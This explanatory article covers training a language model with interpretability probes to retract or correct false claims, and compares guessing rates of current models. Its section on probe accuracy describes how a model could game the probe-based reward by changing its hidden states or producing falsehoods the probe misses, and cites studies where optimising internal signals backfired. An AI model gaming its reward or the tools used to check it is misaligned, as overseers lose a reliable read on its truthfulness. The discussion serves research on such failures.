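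1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a short comment to that effect.
3. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded.
4. Their score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, becomes the reward.

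A model can decline after it has answered, by retracting the answer. In one example, the model called Grace Kelly's mother "Margaret Mae Murray, a former showgirl", then added that it did not recognise the name and that the user should look into it.

The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. Using the trained probes to score the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

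### Where the 58% reduction came from

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from changes in what the model wrote unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Much of the middle part needed no reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports that the original model achieved a 24.9-point reduction in the same way when the probes flagged which claims to reconsider. A visible correction early in an answer seems to make the model more careful afterwards.

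The 10-point change is small, but writing less doesn't fully explain it, because the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

On the trained model's answers, with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes found only 56% of all false claims. Of the false claims they found, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

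### Whether the probe stays accurate

A model rewarded using a probe may learn to satisfy the probe instead of telling the truth. It could change its hidden states so that false claims look true to the probe, or learn to write the kinds of false claim that the probe misses. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* repeats a common warning that optimising against a tool for reading a model's internals eventually ruins the tool.

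Prasad and colleagues guarded against the first problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They applied the probes to the frozen copy's hidden states as it processed text generated by the model in training. The model in training therefore could not increase its reward just by changing its own hidden states.

After 360 training steps, the researchers switched the reward probes from the frozen copy's hidden states to the trained model's and used them to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same as with the frozen copy. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run with fairly short training.

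A frozen copy can't prevent the second problem. Gemini, which could search the web, also found fewer false claims after training, which is evidence that the reward still tracked the truth to some extent. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so if it tended to accept a certain kind of falsehood, such falsehoods would have passed both the reward and the final test.

Other attempts to use internal signals as rewards have gone worse. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could identify correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly in a model with 500 million parameters. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a robotics study, found that a reward based on internal features could increase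 without the robots becoming more successful. Neither study involved recalling facts, but both show that a signal can predict success well and still be a poor thing to optimise.

A reward probe could reinforce borrowed facts even if its accuracy never falls. If it scores associated errors much like correct answers from the start, training will reward the model for keeping them. Prasad and colleagues did not sort the false claims by where they came from. Their other Grace Kelly example concerns a family estate called "Kylemore Manor", which the model later said did not exist. Kylemore is a famous abbey in the west of Ireland and Kelly's family was of Irish descent, so the name may have been borrowed. If so, the system caught at least one substitution, but a single example whose source is a guess is weak evidence about the other false claims.

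### How often current models guess

Some recent tests do penalise guessing. In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions whose main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Like Kalai and colleagues, the company argued that tests without such a penalty encourage models to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). All but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

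The company also reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' tests put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 59% at maximum effort.

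The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 percentage points between two versions of Gemini. Changes this large with little gain in accuracy suggest that developers can alter a model's willingness to guess without teaching it many new facts. The companies have not explained how they did it, so we can't tell from these figures whether penalties, refusal examples or something else made the difference.

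A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. The lowest rate on one of Artificial Analysis' lists, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Here are two imaginary models with rates close to those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each answering 100 questions. Their accuracy figures are invented:

| | Frequent guesser | Rare guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 24 | 3 |
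| Declined | 16 | 77 |
| Guessing rate | 60% | 4% |
| Score if *c* = 1 | 36 | 17 |
| Score if *c* = 3 | −12 | 11 |

The frequent guesser is the better choice when errors are cheap, and the rare guesser is better once *c* exceeds about 1.9.

The guessing rate also counts all wrong answers the same way, whether the model gave a random date or a fact borrowed from a famous entity. A model could reach 4% by declining nearly all the questions where it has little basis for a guess, while still answering confidently whenever a famous name or a common answer misleads it. Checking for this would require applying the test for borrowing to the remaining wrong answers.
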